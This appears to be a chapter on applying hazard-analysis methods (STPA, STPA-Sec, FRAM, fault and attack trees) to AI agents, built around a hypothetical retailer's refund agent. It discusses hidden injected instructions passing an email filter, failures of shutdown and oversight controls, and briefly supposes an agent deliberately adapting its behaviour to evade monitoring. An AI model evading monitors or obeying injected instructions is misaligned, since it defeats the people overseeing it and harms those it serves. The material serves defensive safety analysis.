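After an accident, investigators know which hazard mattered and can easily name the question that experts should have asked. Before the Mars Polar Lander reached Mars, the false touchdown signal was one possibility among many, and the experts had to divide their time between all of them. JPL's board later listed 33 ways the lander could have failed and considered seven plausible. Judging whether a method would have helped therefore also requires counting the other questions it would have raised and the time needed to answer them.

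Hazards caught in time leave much less of a record than failures do. If the engineer who pressed the touchdown button too early had done so before the landing, Lockheed Martin could have corrected one line of code, and hardly anyone outside the project would have heard of it. The joint review credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in a safety record of about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. This record does not excuse the failures with MCAS, but two crashes alone are a poor basis for judging how often the process misses a hazard.

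The same problem affects studies that look for failures throughout an organisation. *Applying the Lessons from the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident* (Kabanov and Madnick, 2021) reconstructs the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, which affected 148 million people. It compares the course of the attack with the company's control structure and identifies 19 systemic failures at four levels. An investigator might find just as many at a company that no one has attacked. Without examining such a company for comparison, we can't tell which of the 19 failures made the breach more likely.

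These cases also cannot show how often hazards fall between documents, because they are well known for illustrating divided responsibility. A random sample of accidents might contain far more cases of plain neglect.

These cases show that a hazard analysis is not enough to make a system safe. The Nimrod had a safety case that took years to produce, the 737 MAX had a functional hazard assessment, and more than 50 experts had studied the Mars Polar Lander's descent. The cases don't show that hazard analysis is useless, because the investigators had no reason to count the dangers that these analyses found in time. But if a supplier tells the retailer that it has done a hazard analysis of the refund agent, the retailer should still ask which hazards remain open and what the supplier assumed about the retailer's staff.

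## How does STPA find missing safeguards?

The retailer's responsibility table shows who has to do each part of a safeguard, but not what happens if someone acts at the wrong moment or acts correctly without any effect. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases. The analyst lists the commands that people and machines give in a system and works out how each one could lead to harm.

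### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Many older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, a tank corrodes, the weakened metal bursts under pressure and the fragments injure someone. Engineers then try to make each failure less likely or put a barrier between one failure and the next.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that this approach overlooks accidents in which every part works as designed. One of their examples is a ferry service in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. Although neither the devices nor the ferries had failed, the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

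STPA uses a broader accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, an accident happens when the people and machines in charge of a system do not keep its behaviour within safe limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can a late warning, a missing instruction or a conflict between two sensible commands. The retailer's double payment after a restart counts as an accident in this model, even though the stop command, the revoked credentials and the log all worked.

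This matters for control catalogues because most entries describe a single part, such as a filter, a log or a named person.

### The four steps

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system what they want to avoid. The retailer wants to avoid losing money (L1) and failing customers who are owed a refund (L2). The hazards are then:

- H1: the retailer is paying refunds to people who aren't entitled to them (leads to L1).
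- H2: the retailer isn't paying refunds that it owes (leads to L2).

Leveson and Thomas recommend defining hazards as states of the whole system rather than failures of one part, so "the email filter fails" would be a poor hazard. They also suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because it is hard to see what is missing from a long list.

As in STECA, the analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint. H1 becomes "the retailer must not pay refunds to people who aren't entitled to them". A second constraint covers the case where this happens anyway, and might be "the retailer must detect and stop wrongful refunds before they cost more than $5,000". The constraints shouldn't name a solution yet, because the first one that comes to mind may not be the best.

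**The control structure.** Next, the analyst draws the same kind of diagram as in STECA, with the highest authority at the top, commands going down and feedback going up. The same information fits in a table:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback required by C1 to C8 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Stop or restart the agent; approve refunds above $500 | Requests for approval above $500 |
| Platform team | Revoke the agent's credentials | None |
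| Security | None over the agent | Log of tool calls; alerts |
| Refund agent | Order a refund from the payment service | None |

Sometimes this step alone reveals a flaw. Leveson and Thomas mention feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it, and the retailer's security team gets feedback of this kind.

The drawing shows only that a command exists. It doesn't show that anyone will give it in time or that it will work.

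**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For "stop the agent", the result might be:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Operations doesn't stop the agent while it is ordering wrongful refunds | H1 |
| Given in the wrong situation | Operations stops the agent while it is working normally | H2 |
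| Given in the wrong situation | Operations stops the agent after it has sent a payment but before it has marked the email as settled | H1 |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Operations stops the agent after wrongful refunds have cost more than $5,000 | H1 |
| Ended too soon or kept up too long | Operations lets the agent resume before anyone has found the cause | H1 |

Each entry has to include the situation, because nobody would build a command into the system if it were unsafe in every situation. Duration only matters for commands that last. If "stop" and "restart" are separate commands, the final entry belongs under "restart", as a command given too early, but the analyst finds the same problem either way.

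An entry belongs in the analysis even if a safeguard already exists, because STPA is a worst-case method. If operations did nothing, the platform team could revoke the agent's credentials, but in the worst case nobody asks them to.

Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, received an unsafe order from another controller or had an inaccurate picture of what was happening. A separate set of scenarios covers correct commands that didn't work because they never reached the process or the process didn't respond.

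Leveson and Thomas warn against only listing causes, such as "alert delayed" or "manager absent". Each may be harmless alone, so the analyst needs to describe how they combine.

### Three ways to fail to stop the refund agent

In the first scenario, nobody gives the command to stop the agent. An alert about the $50 refunds reaches the security team, which has no authority to give that command. Operations has the authority but only receives requests to approve larger refunds, so it sees no sign of a problem.

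In the second case, operations gives the command too late. The retailer must stop the agent within 15 minutes to keep the loss below $5,000, but C6 allows 24 hours for the review alone.

In the third, operations gives the command in time but it isn't enough. Suppose the payment service pays 400 refunds an hour and the agent orders them faster than that. Operations stops the agent after 12 minutes, when the service has paid 80 refunds worth $4,000 and another 60 orders are queued. The service pays those over the next nine minutes, and the loss rises to $7,000. Revoking the agent's credentials wouldn't help, because the service has already accepted the orders.

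The responsibility table would not have revealed the third scenario, because its columns cover who detects a problem, who decides and who acts, and in that scenario all of them did their jobs.

### From constraints to missing controls

Leveson and Thomas suggest using STPA's results both to shape new designs and to find gaps in existing ones. To check a catalogue, the analyst writes a constraint for each unsafe control action and loss scenario, then looks for a control that enforces the constraint and an owner who must carry out that control.

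| Constraint | Reason for it | Control and owner |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual number of refunds must raise an alert within five minutes | Stop not given | None. Security only has to log calls (C5) and review any alerts (C6) |
| The alert must reach someone with authority to stop the agent | Stop not given | None. C4 names the person, but nobody has to tell them |
| Someone with this authority must be available at all hours | Stop not given | Partly C4, operations. It names one person and no deputy |
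| Staff must stop the agent within 15 minutes of the first wrongful refund | Stop too late | None. C6 allows 24 hours for one part of the process |
| After a stop, the payment service must hold any orders it hasn't paid | Stop has no effect on the queue | None. C2 only prevents new orders |
| Nobody may restart the agent before checking for unfinished payments and finding the cause | Double payment; restart too early | None |
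| Wrongful refunds must stay below $5,000 in total, even if nobody reacts | All of the above | None. C3 only limits single refunds |

One of the seven constraints has partial support in the catalogue and six have none.

The constraint on the total is the most useful because it doesn't depend on anybody noticing the problem. The cap of 20 refunds an hour, which the retailer could have borrowed from AIUC-1, would not satisfy it. At $50 each, the cap would permit $24,000 in refunds over the 24 hours that C6 allows. At $500 each, the most the agent can refund without approval, it would permit $10,000 in a single hour.

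The retailer could instead limit the total in dollars. Once the day's refunds reached $5,000, the payment service would hold any further refunds until a person approved them. This would also catch the queued orders. However, the payment service can't distinguish wrongful refunds from legitimate ones, so the limit would have to count both. If the retailer normally refunds $8,000 a day, honest customers would have to wait every afternoon, which is hazard H2. The retailer would then have to accept a larger possible loss, approve held refunds quickly or find a better way to identify suspicious ones.

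In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) turn such a constraint into a rule that software can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. They adapt STPA by starting from what each person values, such as privacy or timely notice, and treating its absence as a loss. This leads to requirements such as "promptly notify all attendees of a change". They rewrite that requirement as a rule about tool calls, which requires one email to every attendee directly after each change.

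In their design, a program separate from the agent would check every call before it goes through. It could block the call, require another call, allow it or ask the user to confirm. At the retailer, such a program might block refunds after a stop, require the agent to mark an email as settled after each payment, allow small refunds within the daily total and ask a person about the rest.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model, using software that tries every sequence of steps up to a certain length. Without the rules, the software quickly found sequences in which the agent leaked private information. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The guarantee covers only the model and depends on private data being labelled correctly. The researchers had not yet built the program that would check real calls.

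### Uses of STPA on AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that helps with research inside the company that developed it. The scenario comes from an earlier safety case sketch for such an agent. The paper lists six losses and four of the 18 hazards it refers to. It then traces four unsafe control actions to one loss scenario each.

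One of the four is a late shutdown. The safeguards team detects an incident but lets the agent keep working, because the company wants to finish important research and security staff cannot overrule its research leaders. Unlike the retailer's operations staff, this team knows about the problem, but in both cases the people who see the danger lack the authority to end it.

Mylius records which hazards each unsafe control action can lead to and which losses follow from each hazard. The late shutdown leads to 12 of the 18 hazards. These links are useful when something changes. If the company gave security staff the power to shut the agent down, an analyst could look up the affected hazards instead of starting again.

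The analysis identifies several causes that were missing from the original safety case. But that safety case was only a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive, so this is weak evidence that STPA finds more than a careful team would without it. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

In the STPA part of their study, Carlucci and colleagues analyse a coding agent in a similar company. They model three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineer and the agent itself. They derive 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 loss scenarios from seven commands, and group the scenarios into 35 general types.

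In the main example, the safety staff issue a valid command to shut down the agent, but only after it has produced something harmful. Approval may have taken too long, the warning may have been stuck in a queue, or nobody may have noticed it among thousands of routine messages. In another of the 35 types, even a quick command might fail because other automated systems have already picked up the agent's output, as with the retailer's queued refunds. A further type is a command that interrupts an operation halfway, as in the double payment. The list could therefore serve as a set of prompts for companies whose agents do quite different work.

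Carlucci and colleagues write three constraints for each of their eight hazards. The first is meant to prevent the hazard, the second to end it and the third to repair the damage. For example, oversight must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action before the agent completes it. If oversight is too slow, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the agent, check everything it did in the meantime and fix the cause before restarting it.

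Applied to the retailer, this reveals another gap. None of C1 to C8 requires anybody to try to get the $20,000 back.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) helps with the last step of STPA. It takes a simple loop in which a person controls a process that contains an AI system, and lists ways in which properties of AI could cause each part of the loop to fail. Barrett and colleagues expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent, because AI can work so much faster than the people in charge of it. Dependence on a valuable system could also cause failures. For example, a retailer that no longer employs refund clerks might hesitate to stop its agent because nobody else could answer the emails.

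Someone responsible for a particular system can start from a failure and look up possible causes in the list, while a regulator can start from a property of AI and look up the failures it might produce. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the list on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They limit the analysis to one basic loop during normal operation, leaving out interactions between several agents, AI systems that act as controllers, and people who deliberately undermine control. They also leave out the layers of management and regulation above the person in charge, so the list is of little help with a safeguard that five companies share.

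### STPA-Sec and deliberate attacks

Security specialists use a version called STPA-Sec. The first three steps are the same, but in the fourth the analyst asks how an attacker could cause each unsafe control action. For instance, a fraudster might delay the stop command by flooding the retailer's security team with false alerts. A rule that gives refund alerts priority would help against this, and also when the team is just busy.

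*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a test of the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The paper contrasts defenders who implement a prescribed list of controls with defenders who design a system to enforce constraints. In the wargame, one team used STPA-Sec to defend a swarm of surveillance drones that one person supervised with the help of AI. The other team attacked using a modified version of STPA-Sec, without full knowledge of the system.

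Both teams listed the same four losses, though in a different order, and identified most of the same hazards. The defenders missed one hazard, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

The attackers proposed 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the system. The defenders had failed to anticipate 11 of the 21, and 10 at least partly succeeded. In one successful attack, nothing broke, as in the ferry example. The drones left their route to investigate something unclear, as their designers intended, and this drew them away from the real intruder.

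These figures don't show whether STPA-Sec is better than other methods, because no team used a different one. The results also come from a wargame, and for at least one attack the researchers concluded that only a practical test could show whether it would work. Still, the defenders' systematic analysis missed about half of what the attackers came up with. Adding a second team with a different aim may therefore be more useful than giving the first team more time.

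### FRAM and safeguards that weaken

A catalogue that was adequate when its owners adopted it can become inadequate even if nobody breaks a rule. Analysts can look for this kind of decline with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). They describe the work as a set of activities and record up to six things about each one: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it and how much time it has. The product of one activity often starts or regulates another. Analysts follow these links and consider what would happen if several activities varied at once, each within its normal range.

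Carlucci and colleagues model the coding agent with six activities and find four patterns. Each has a likely counterpart at the retailer:

| Pattern | Coding agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controls drift together | Staff add exceptions to permissions and remove alert rules that have never caught anything, while reviewers face more and more code | Operations raises the approval limit, security switches off alerts that are mostly false and the platform team adds permissions |
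| A new model arrives | The model changes overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one | The new model passes the tests in C8, but the alerts still suit the old model's refunds |
| The agent's work becomes the standard | Staff and automated tests judge new code against code that the agent wrote | Security works out a "normal" number of refunds from months in which the agent issued them |
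| The explanation shapes the review | The reviewer reads the agent's reasons along with the code and looks for confirmation | The person approving a large refund reads the agent's summary of the complaint before the customer's email |

The first pattern is dangerous because staff are all under the same pressure to work faster and receive fewer false alarms, so they loosen several safeguards in the same direction. Each change may be reasonable if the other safeguards remain strict. None of C1 to C8 requires the retailer to look at these changes together, so a quarterly review of all exceptions and raised limits would be a sensible addition. It could include figures that Carlucci and colleagues recommend for audits, such as the number and age of exceptions and the time between an alert and a response.

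The other patterns also suggest controls. The retailer could adjust its alerts whenever the model changes, have a person check a random sample of refunds, and show approvers the customer's email before the agent's summary.

FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work by observing them directly. Carlucci and colleagues only had public documents, so their patterns are plausible but unconfirmed. They also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because it doesn't hold for AI agents. They discarded two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it only concerned ordinary software quality management.

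They suggest using STECA first to find missing roles, then STPA, then FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel in their study.

### Objections and replies

STPA's results depend on the analyst, who decides which losses matter, where the system ends and who counts as a controller. Carlucci and colleagues accept that another team would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards, but they argue that the method leaves a record of these decisions, so others can check them.

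Some mistakes also do little damage. If an analyst wrongly records a command as feedback, the third step won't cover it, but Leveson and Thomas note that the fourth step will, because the analyst then considers missing and late feedback. In the drone wargame, the two teams agreed on the losses and most of the hazards, and diverged widely only over the attacks. This suggests that the early steps are fairly stable and that a second analyst would add most in the last step.

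Some of the apparent disagreement may come from wording. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which language models draft an STPA. An early version reported that two models disagreed completely, when they had used different names for the same controllers. Comparing entries by meaning instead of by shared words raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points.

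The amount of output is a more practical problem. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, each of which can have several loss scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues got about 11 scenarios per unsafe control action and found them too detailed to use until they grouped them.

Leveson and Thomas recommend ranking the results by the losses they lead to, and Mylius suggests following only the unsafe control actions that lead to the most important loss. This works less well when most hazards lead to the same losses. In the coding agent study, all eight hazards can damage the company's reputation and seven can make people lose control of its code or infrastructure, so ranking them by loss would hardly separate them. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their results because they had no data on how often each problem occurs or how much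 harm it does. A company can do better if it has its own figures. The retailer, for example, knows that a missed alert could cost it $20,000 an hour and that a double payment usually costs $50.

STPA may take less time than critics expect. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, this is Google's account of its own trial, which concerned the reliability of a service, not an AI agent.

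STPA can still miss unsafe control actions, although Leveson and Thomas describe its four types as "provably complete". That description is logically reasonable, because a command is either given or not, and if it is given, the fault must lie in the situation, the timing or the duration. But it only means that no fifth type exists. The analyst still has to think of the right situations, and can't examine a command that is missing from the control structure. If the retailer's analyst had forgotten that operations can restart the agent, they might have missed the double payment, however careful they were in the later steps.

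The same limit applies to software. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues creates an entry for every combination of controller, command and type, and the model must either fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping an entry, but the model also lists the controllers and commands, so it can still leave some out. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) argues that AI drafts can also make human reviewers less thorough, because they spend their time checking what the AI found instead of searching for what it missed. An analyst who uses such a tool would benefit from writing down some hazards before reading the draft.

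Barrett and colleagues say they know of no hazard analysis method that can guarantee finding every hazard. So although an empty row in the retailer's table is good evidence of a gap, a table with no empty rows would not be good evidence that the catalogue is complete.

Another weakness of FRAM for AI agents is its assumption that activities vary because people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid monitoring would break this assumption. Carlucci and colleagues reply that none of their four patterns depends on such intent, so the patterns can occur even with a well-behaved agent. A company that also wants to guard against deliberate evasion has to examine it separately, for example by using STPA-Sec and treating the agent as the attacker.

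## What do fault trees and attack trees add?

With a fault tree, the analyst starts from one unwanted event and works back to the combinations of smaller events that would cause it, whereas in STPA the analyst starts from a command and asks what harm it could do. Engineers first used fault trees in 1961 to study a missile launch control system (Jahanian, 2025, *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*). For a control catalogue, the method is mainly useful for checking whether three safeguards against the same loss really provide three layers of protection.

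### A fault tree for the refund agent

The top event is the one under study, and basic events are those the analyst doesn't break down further. Gates connect the events. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one does.

Suppose the retailer wants to know how the agent could lose more than $10,000 before anyone stops it. At $20,000 an hour, that takes just over half an hour. The tree looks like this:

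- **Loss above $10,000 before anyone stops the agent** (AND)
  - The agent issues wrongful $50 refunds (OR)
    - Hidden instructions pass the filter
    - The agent repeats an error
    - Somebody puts an untested model change into use
  - Nobody blocks the refunds at approval
  - Nobody stops the agent within half an hour

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) advises analysts to move down the tree one step at a time and look only for immediate causes. If the retailer's analyst broke down the last branch, the immediate causes would be that nobody orders a stop, or that somebody does but the order has no effect. An analyst who went straight to "security missed the alert" would overlook the second possibility, which includes cases where refunds are still waiting in the payment service's queue.

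A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst starts at the top and replaces each event with whatever lies below it. Events under an AND gate stay together in one row, and each event under an OR gate gets a row of its own. The refund tree starts as a single row (wrongful refunds, no block, no stop) and ends as three:

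1. Hidden instructions pass the filter, no block at approval, no stop in time.
2. The agent repeats an error, no block at approval, no stop in time.
3. Untested model change, no block at approval, no stop in time.

The analyst still has to check whether all three conditions in each row are failures. The last two hold even when every team does its job, so the system is less safe than it looks. Control C3 requires approval only above $500, so nobody ever has to approve a $50 refund. C6 gives the security team 24 hours to review an alert, and no other control sets a deadline for stopping the agent.

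Stamatelatos and colleagues have a "No Miracles" rule for such cases. If a part of the system lets a problem through when it works normally, the analyst must assume that it works normally. The approval rule lets small refunds through in this way, so the analyst cannot assume that a clerk will happen to notice them.

Removing the conditions that always hold leaves three minimal cut sets with one event each, so any one of the three events is enough to cause the loss. The first two are gaps, because a filter can miss an instruction and an agent can repeat an error even when the retailer meets all eight controls. The third requires someone to break C8, so it is a weak point in the system but not a gap in the catalogue.

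### The probability calculation

The probability that several events all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the events are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely, the analyst can simply multiply their separate probabilities. For an OR gate with two independent events, the formula is:

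P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

For example, if there is a 0.06 chance that nobody orders a stop and a 0.04 chance that the order has no effect, the chance of no stop is 0.06 + 0.04 − (0.06 × 0.04) = 0.0976. Analysts often leave out the subtraction when the probabilities are small, which here gives 0.1. Jahanian explains that this can only make the result too high, which is the safer direction for an error.

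For illustration, suppose an attack has a 0.02 chance of passing the filter and triggering wrongful refunds, and each of the two later safeguards has a 0.1 chance of failing.

| | Assuming independence | With the catalogue as written |
|---|---|---|
| Attack passes the filter | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| No block at approval | 0.1 | 1 |
| No stop within half an hour | 0.1 | 1 |
| Loss above $10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

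The first column gives one large loss in 5,000 attacks and the second gives one in 50, a hundred times as many. The 0.1 for approval may be accurate for the refunds that people check, if they miss one wrongful refund in ten. But the calculation should use the chance that approval fails given a run of $50 refunds, which is 1.

The corrected figure covers only the safeguards in the catalogue, so it leaves out the chance that staff would step in anyway. If someone at the retailer happened to stop the agent in time in half of all cases, the chance of a large loss would be 0.01, still 50 times the first estimate.

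### Common causes

The retailer could repair its tree by adding two safeguards. The payment service would refuse refunds above a daily limit, and an automatic alert would prompt the security team to phone the operations team, who would stop the agent. Suppose both safeguards count refunds using the log that C5 requires. Both then fail if the log stops recording. The limit also fails if someone sets it wrongly, and the alert also fails if nobody answers the phone.

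Expanding the two branches gives four combinations:

- limit set wrongly, nobody answers
- limit set wrongly, log stops
- log stops, nobody answers
- log stops

The second and third aren't minimal, because a stopped log alone defeats both safeguards. The analyst deletes them, which leaves wrongful refunds together with a stopped log as the cause of the loss.

This only works if the log has the same name in both branches. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that if the same event appears under two names, the calculation will count one failure as two. That could easily happen when different teams own the safeguards. The platform team might write "transaction feed" and the security team "tool log" without noticing that they mean the same file.

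A failure like this, which disables several safeguards at once, has a common cause. The NASA handbook gives an example with three components that each fail once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion uses. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, they fail together about once in 100,000 uses, which is 10,000 times as often.

A shared cause raises the chance of a joint failure by a larger factor when the separate safeguards are more reliable. If the retailer's limit and alert each fail one time in ten, and a tenth of those failures come from the log, the shared cause roughly doubles the chance that both fail, from 1% to 2%. If each safeguard failed only once in 1,000 times, with a tenth of the failures still coming from the log, a joint failure would be about 100 times as likely as if the safeguards failed independently.

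In a well-known case, a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, according to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*. The cables that controlled the plant's safety systems were not physically separated. Design flaws, installation mistakes and maintenance errors can also act as common causes. For an AI agent, the model is an obvious candidate. If the retailer used the same model to run the agent and to screen its emails, an instruction that got past the screen might also fool the agent.

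### Attack trees and tagged steps

An attack tree has the same gates as a fault tree, but its top event is something an attacker wants. Attackers can try again, so the calculation has to account for repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 0.02 chance of success, a fraudster who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 0.0002 chance, that falls to 2%. An attacker who learned from each failure would have a higher chance in both cases.

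An attack tree also leaves out causes that don't involve an attacker, so a retailer that drew only an attack tree would miss the second cut set in the fault tree.

The security consultant Christian Schneider links attack trees to a control catalogue in *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026). The procedure has eight steps:

1. Map the system to five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents.
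2. List the points in each zone where an attacker could introduce something.
3. Follow realistic attacks from zone to zone.
4. Draw attack trees for the most serious ones.
5. Tag each step in a tree with one of OWASP's ten agent risks.
6. Use OWASP's crosswalk to find AIUC-1 requirements for that risk, and record a compensating safeguard where none fits.
7. Ask what would happen if each safeguard failed or an attacker got around it.
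8. Check whether any session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, then check that the analysis covers the whole system.

Step 6 is the most useful for finding gaps. The crosswalk only lists candidate requirements, so the analyst has to read each one and decide whether it would block the attack step. For example, the crosswalk lists requirement E006 for a malicious tool from an outside supplier, but Schneider points out that E006 covers checks on model suppliers. Applying it to tool developers may be sensible, but the organisation should record this as its own extension.

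The retailer's tags might look like this:

| Step in the attack | OWASP risk | Candidate in AIUC-1 | Entry beside the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions pass the filter | Goal hijack | B002 and B005, on detecting and filtering inputs | C7 fits |
| The agent orders refunds that nobody is owed | Tool misuse | D003, limits on tool calls | No match in C1 to C8; add a limit |
| Nobody has to approve a $50 refund | Tool misuse | D003, human approval (supplemental) | Accepted, because the new limit covers small refunds |
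| Nobody stops the agent within half an hour | Goal hijack | C009, real-time intervention (optional) | Compensating safeguard: a person on duty must stop it within 15 minutes |

Someone will eventually revise the retailer's controls to match the standard, and they are likely to remove a safeguard that isn't mandatory. If the last entry names the step that the safeguard blocks, they can see what removing it would allow.

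Step 8 also reveals a problem, because the refund agent has all three properties. It reads emails from strangers, can send replies and presumably has access to customer records. Schneider recommends removing one of the properties, because checking each step separately won't make such a session safe. The retailer might let the agent see only the record of the customer it is answering, which would reduce the risk of it sending someone else's address.

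Schneider also compared the eight weak areas in OWASP's crosswalk with the July 2026 release of AIUC-1. The new release largely covers one of them, the controls on which tools exist and what the agent does with them, and partly covers the other seven. Limits on the rate and size of transactions now apply by default, which would help the retailer. Schneider still found nothing on kill switches for a compromised agent, although the optional C009 comes close. Many of the additions are supplemental, so an auditor checks them only if the company puts them in scope.

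Schneider therefore recommends treating the tree as the main record and deriving the auditor's list from it. This is sound advice for finding gaps, since a company that starts from the standard has no reason to look for a step the standard omits. But Schneider sells such assessments, and the supporting evidence is weak. Schneider cites a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues in which users found a related kind of tree easy to understand and useful, but this does not establish that they found more gaps with it.

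### Missing branches

A fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that it covers the faults the analyst considers realistic, not every possible cause. These omissions matter more because readers tend not to notice when a branch is missing.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on this question in 1978 and described them again in *Facts vs. Fears*. They showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. One group saw the full tree, which had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. In the instructions, the researchers mentioned that the main branches probably didn't cover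 all possibilities.

If people had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those failures to "other". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches removed | People | Share given to "other" | Share if they had allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | |
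| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could see. A second study had the same result, and people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall chance of a car failing to start.

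Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, but the mechanics did a little better than this suggests. With the same three branches missing, the students made about 16% of the necessary correction and the mechanics about 41%. Experience seems to have helped, although the groups of mechanics were small and still made less than half of the necessary correction.

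The original paper, reprinted as *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), also reports that people gave a branch more weight when it was split in two. Whoever draws the tree can therefore influence the result without adding or removing any information.

Later researchers found the effect again and looked for its cause. One possibility is that readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and could trace none of the underestimate to it. They found that people mostly failed to think of the missing causes, and that unclear categories sometimes made the underestimate worse.

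The five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* support a different explanation. People seem to start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share for "other" is 14% with seven categories and 25% with four, far below the 47% or 61% that the shortened trees required. This would also explain why splitting a branch gives it more weight. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, which fits the mechanics' results, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

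In all these experiments, people judged probabilities using categories that someone else had chosen, so the results don't measure how often trained analysts forget a branch when they draw a tree themselves. But they do suggest that if the retailer's analyst left out "the agent repeats an error", a manager reading the tree probably wouldn't notice the omission, and adding a box for "other causes" would help only a little. As with AI drafts of an STPA, the reviewer should write down possible causes before seeing the tree.

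Even a complete tree can mislead if nobody tests its entries, as happened with the false touchdown signal in the Mars Polar Lander's tree.

### Gradual change and unknown probabilities

In a standard fault tree, an event either happens or doesn't. Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that partial failures are hard to fit in. A slow decline is even harder. If operations raises the approval limit a little every month, "approval too weak" doesn't become true at any obvious moment. The analyst can choose a threshold, such as $1,000, but only if they expect the drift.

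Fault tree analysts usually leave out errors of commission, in which a person does something wrong rather than failing to do something, because the possibilities are hard to limit. This causes trouble with AI agents, since wrong actions are the main worry. In the retailer's tree, the single box "The agent repeats an error" could stand for hundreds of different mistakes.

Analysts also cut feedback loops to avoid circular logic, so no system appears as a cause of its own failure. This can hide real problems, such as alerts that security based on the agent's own past refunds.

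Carlucci and colleagues decided against using fault trees in their study of AI coding agents because, they argued, the method traces accidents to the failure of individual parts and assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. The second objection is strong. The first applies more to common practice than to the method, since the logic of the gates doesn't require a basic event to be a failure. In the refund tree, for example, the approval rule works as written and still contributes to the loss.

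Estimating the probabilities is a bigger obstacle. Carlucci and colleagues note that a catastrophic loss of control over AI has never happened, that there is no established way to break it into steps with measurable probabilities, and that tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to make up for this. Experts have been too sure of their numbers even in nuclear safety, an older field with far more data. A committee that reviewed a major 1975 study of reactor safety was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but could not tell by how much.

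The retailer is in a better position because it can send test emails through its filter and count how many get past. That count will be less accurate for emails from next year's attackers than for the test emails.

### Testing whether safeguards are separate

Listing the minimal cut sets requires no probabilities, which is the best reply to the objections about data. The retailer could replace the 0.02 in its calculation with any other number and would still find that one event is enough to cause the failure. A tree is very good for testing whether the safeguards already on a list are independent, though it is poor for discovering unknown hazards or forecasting how often they will occur.

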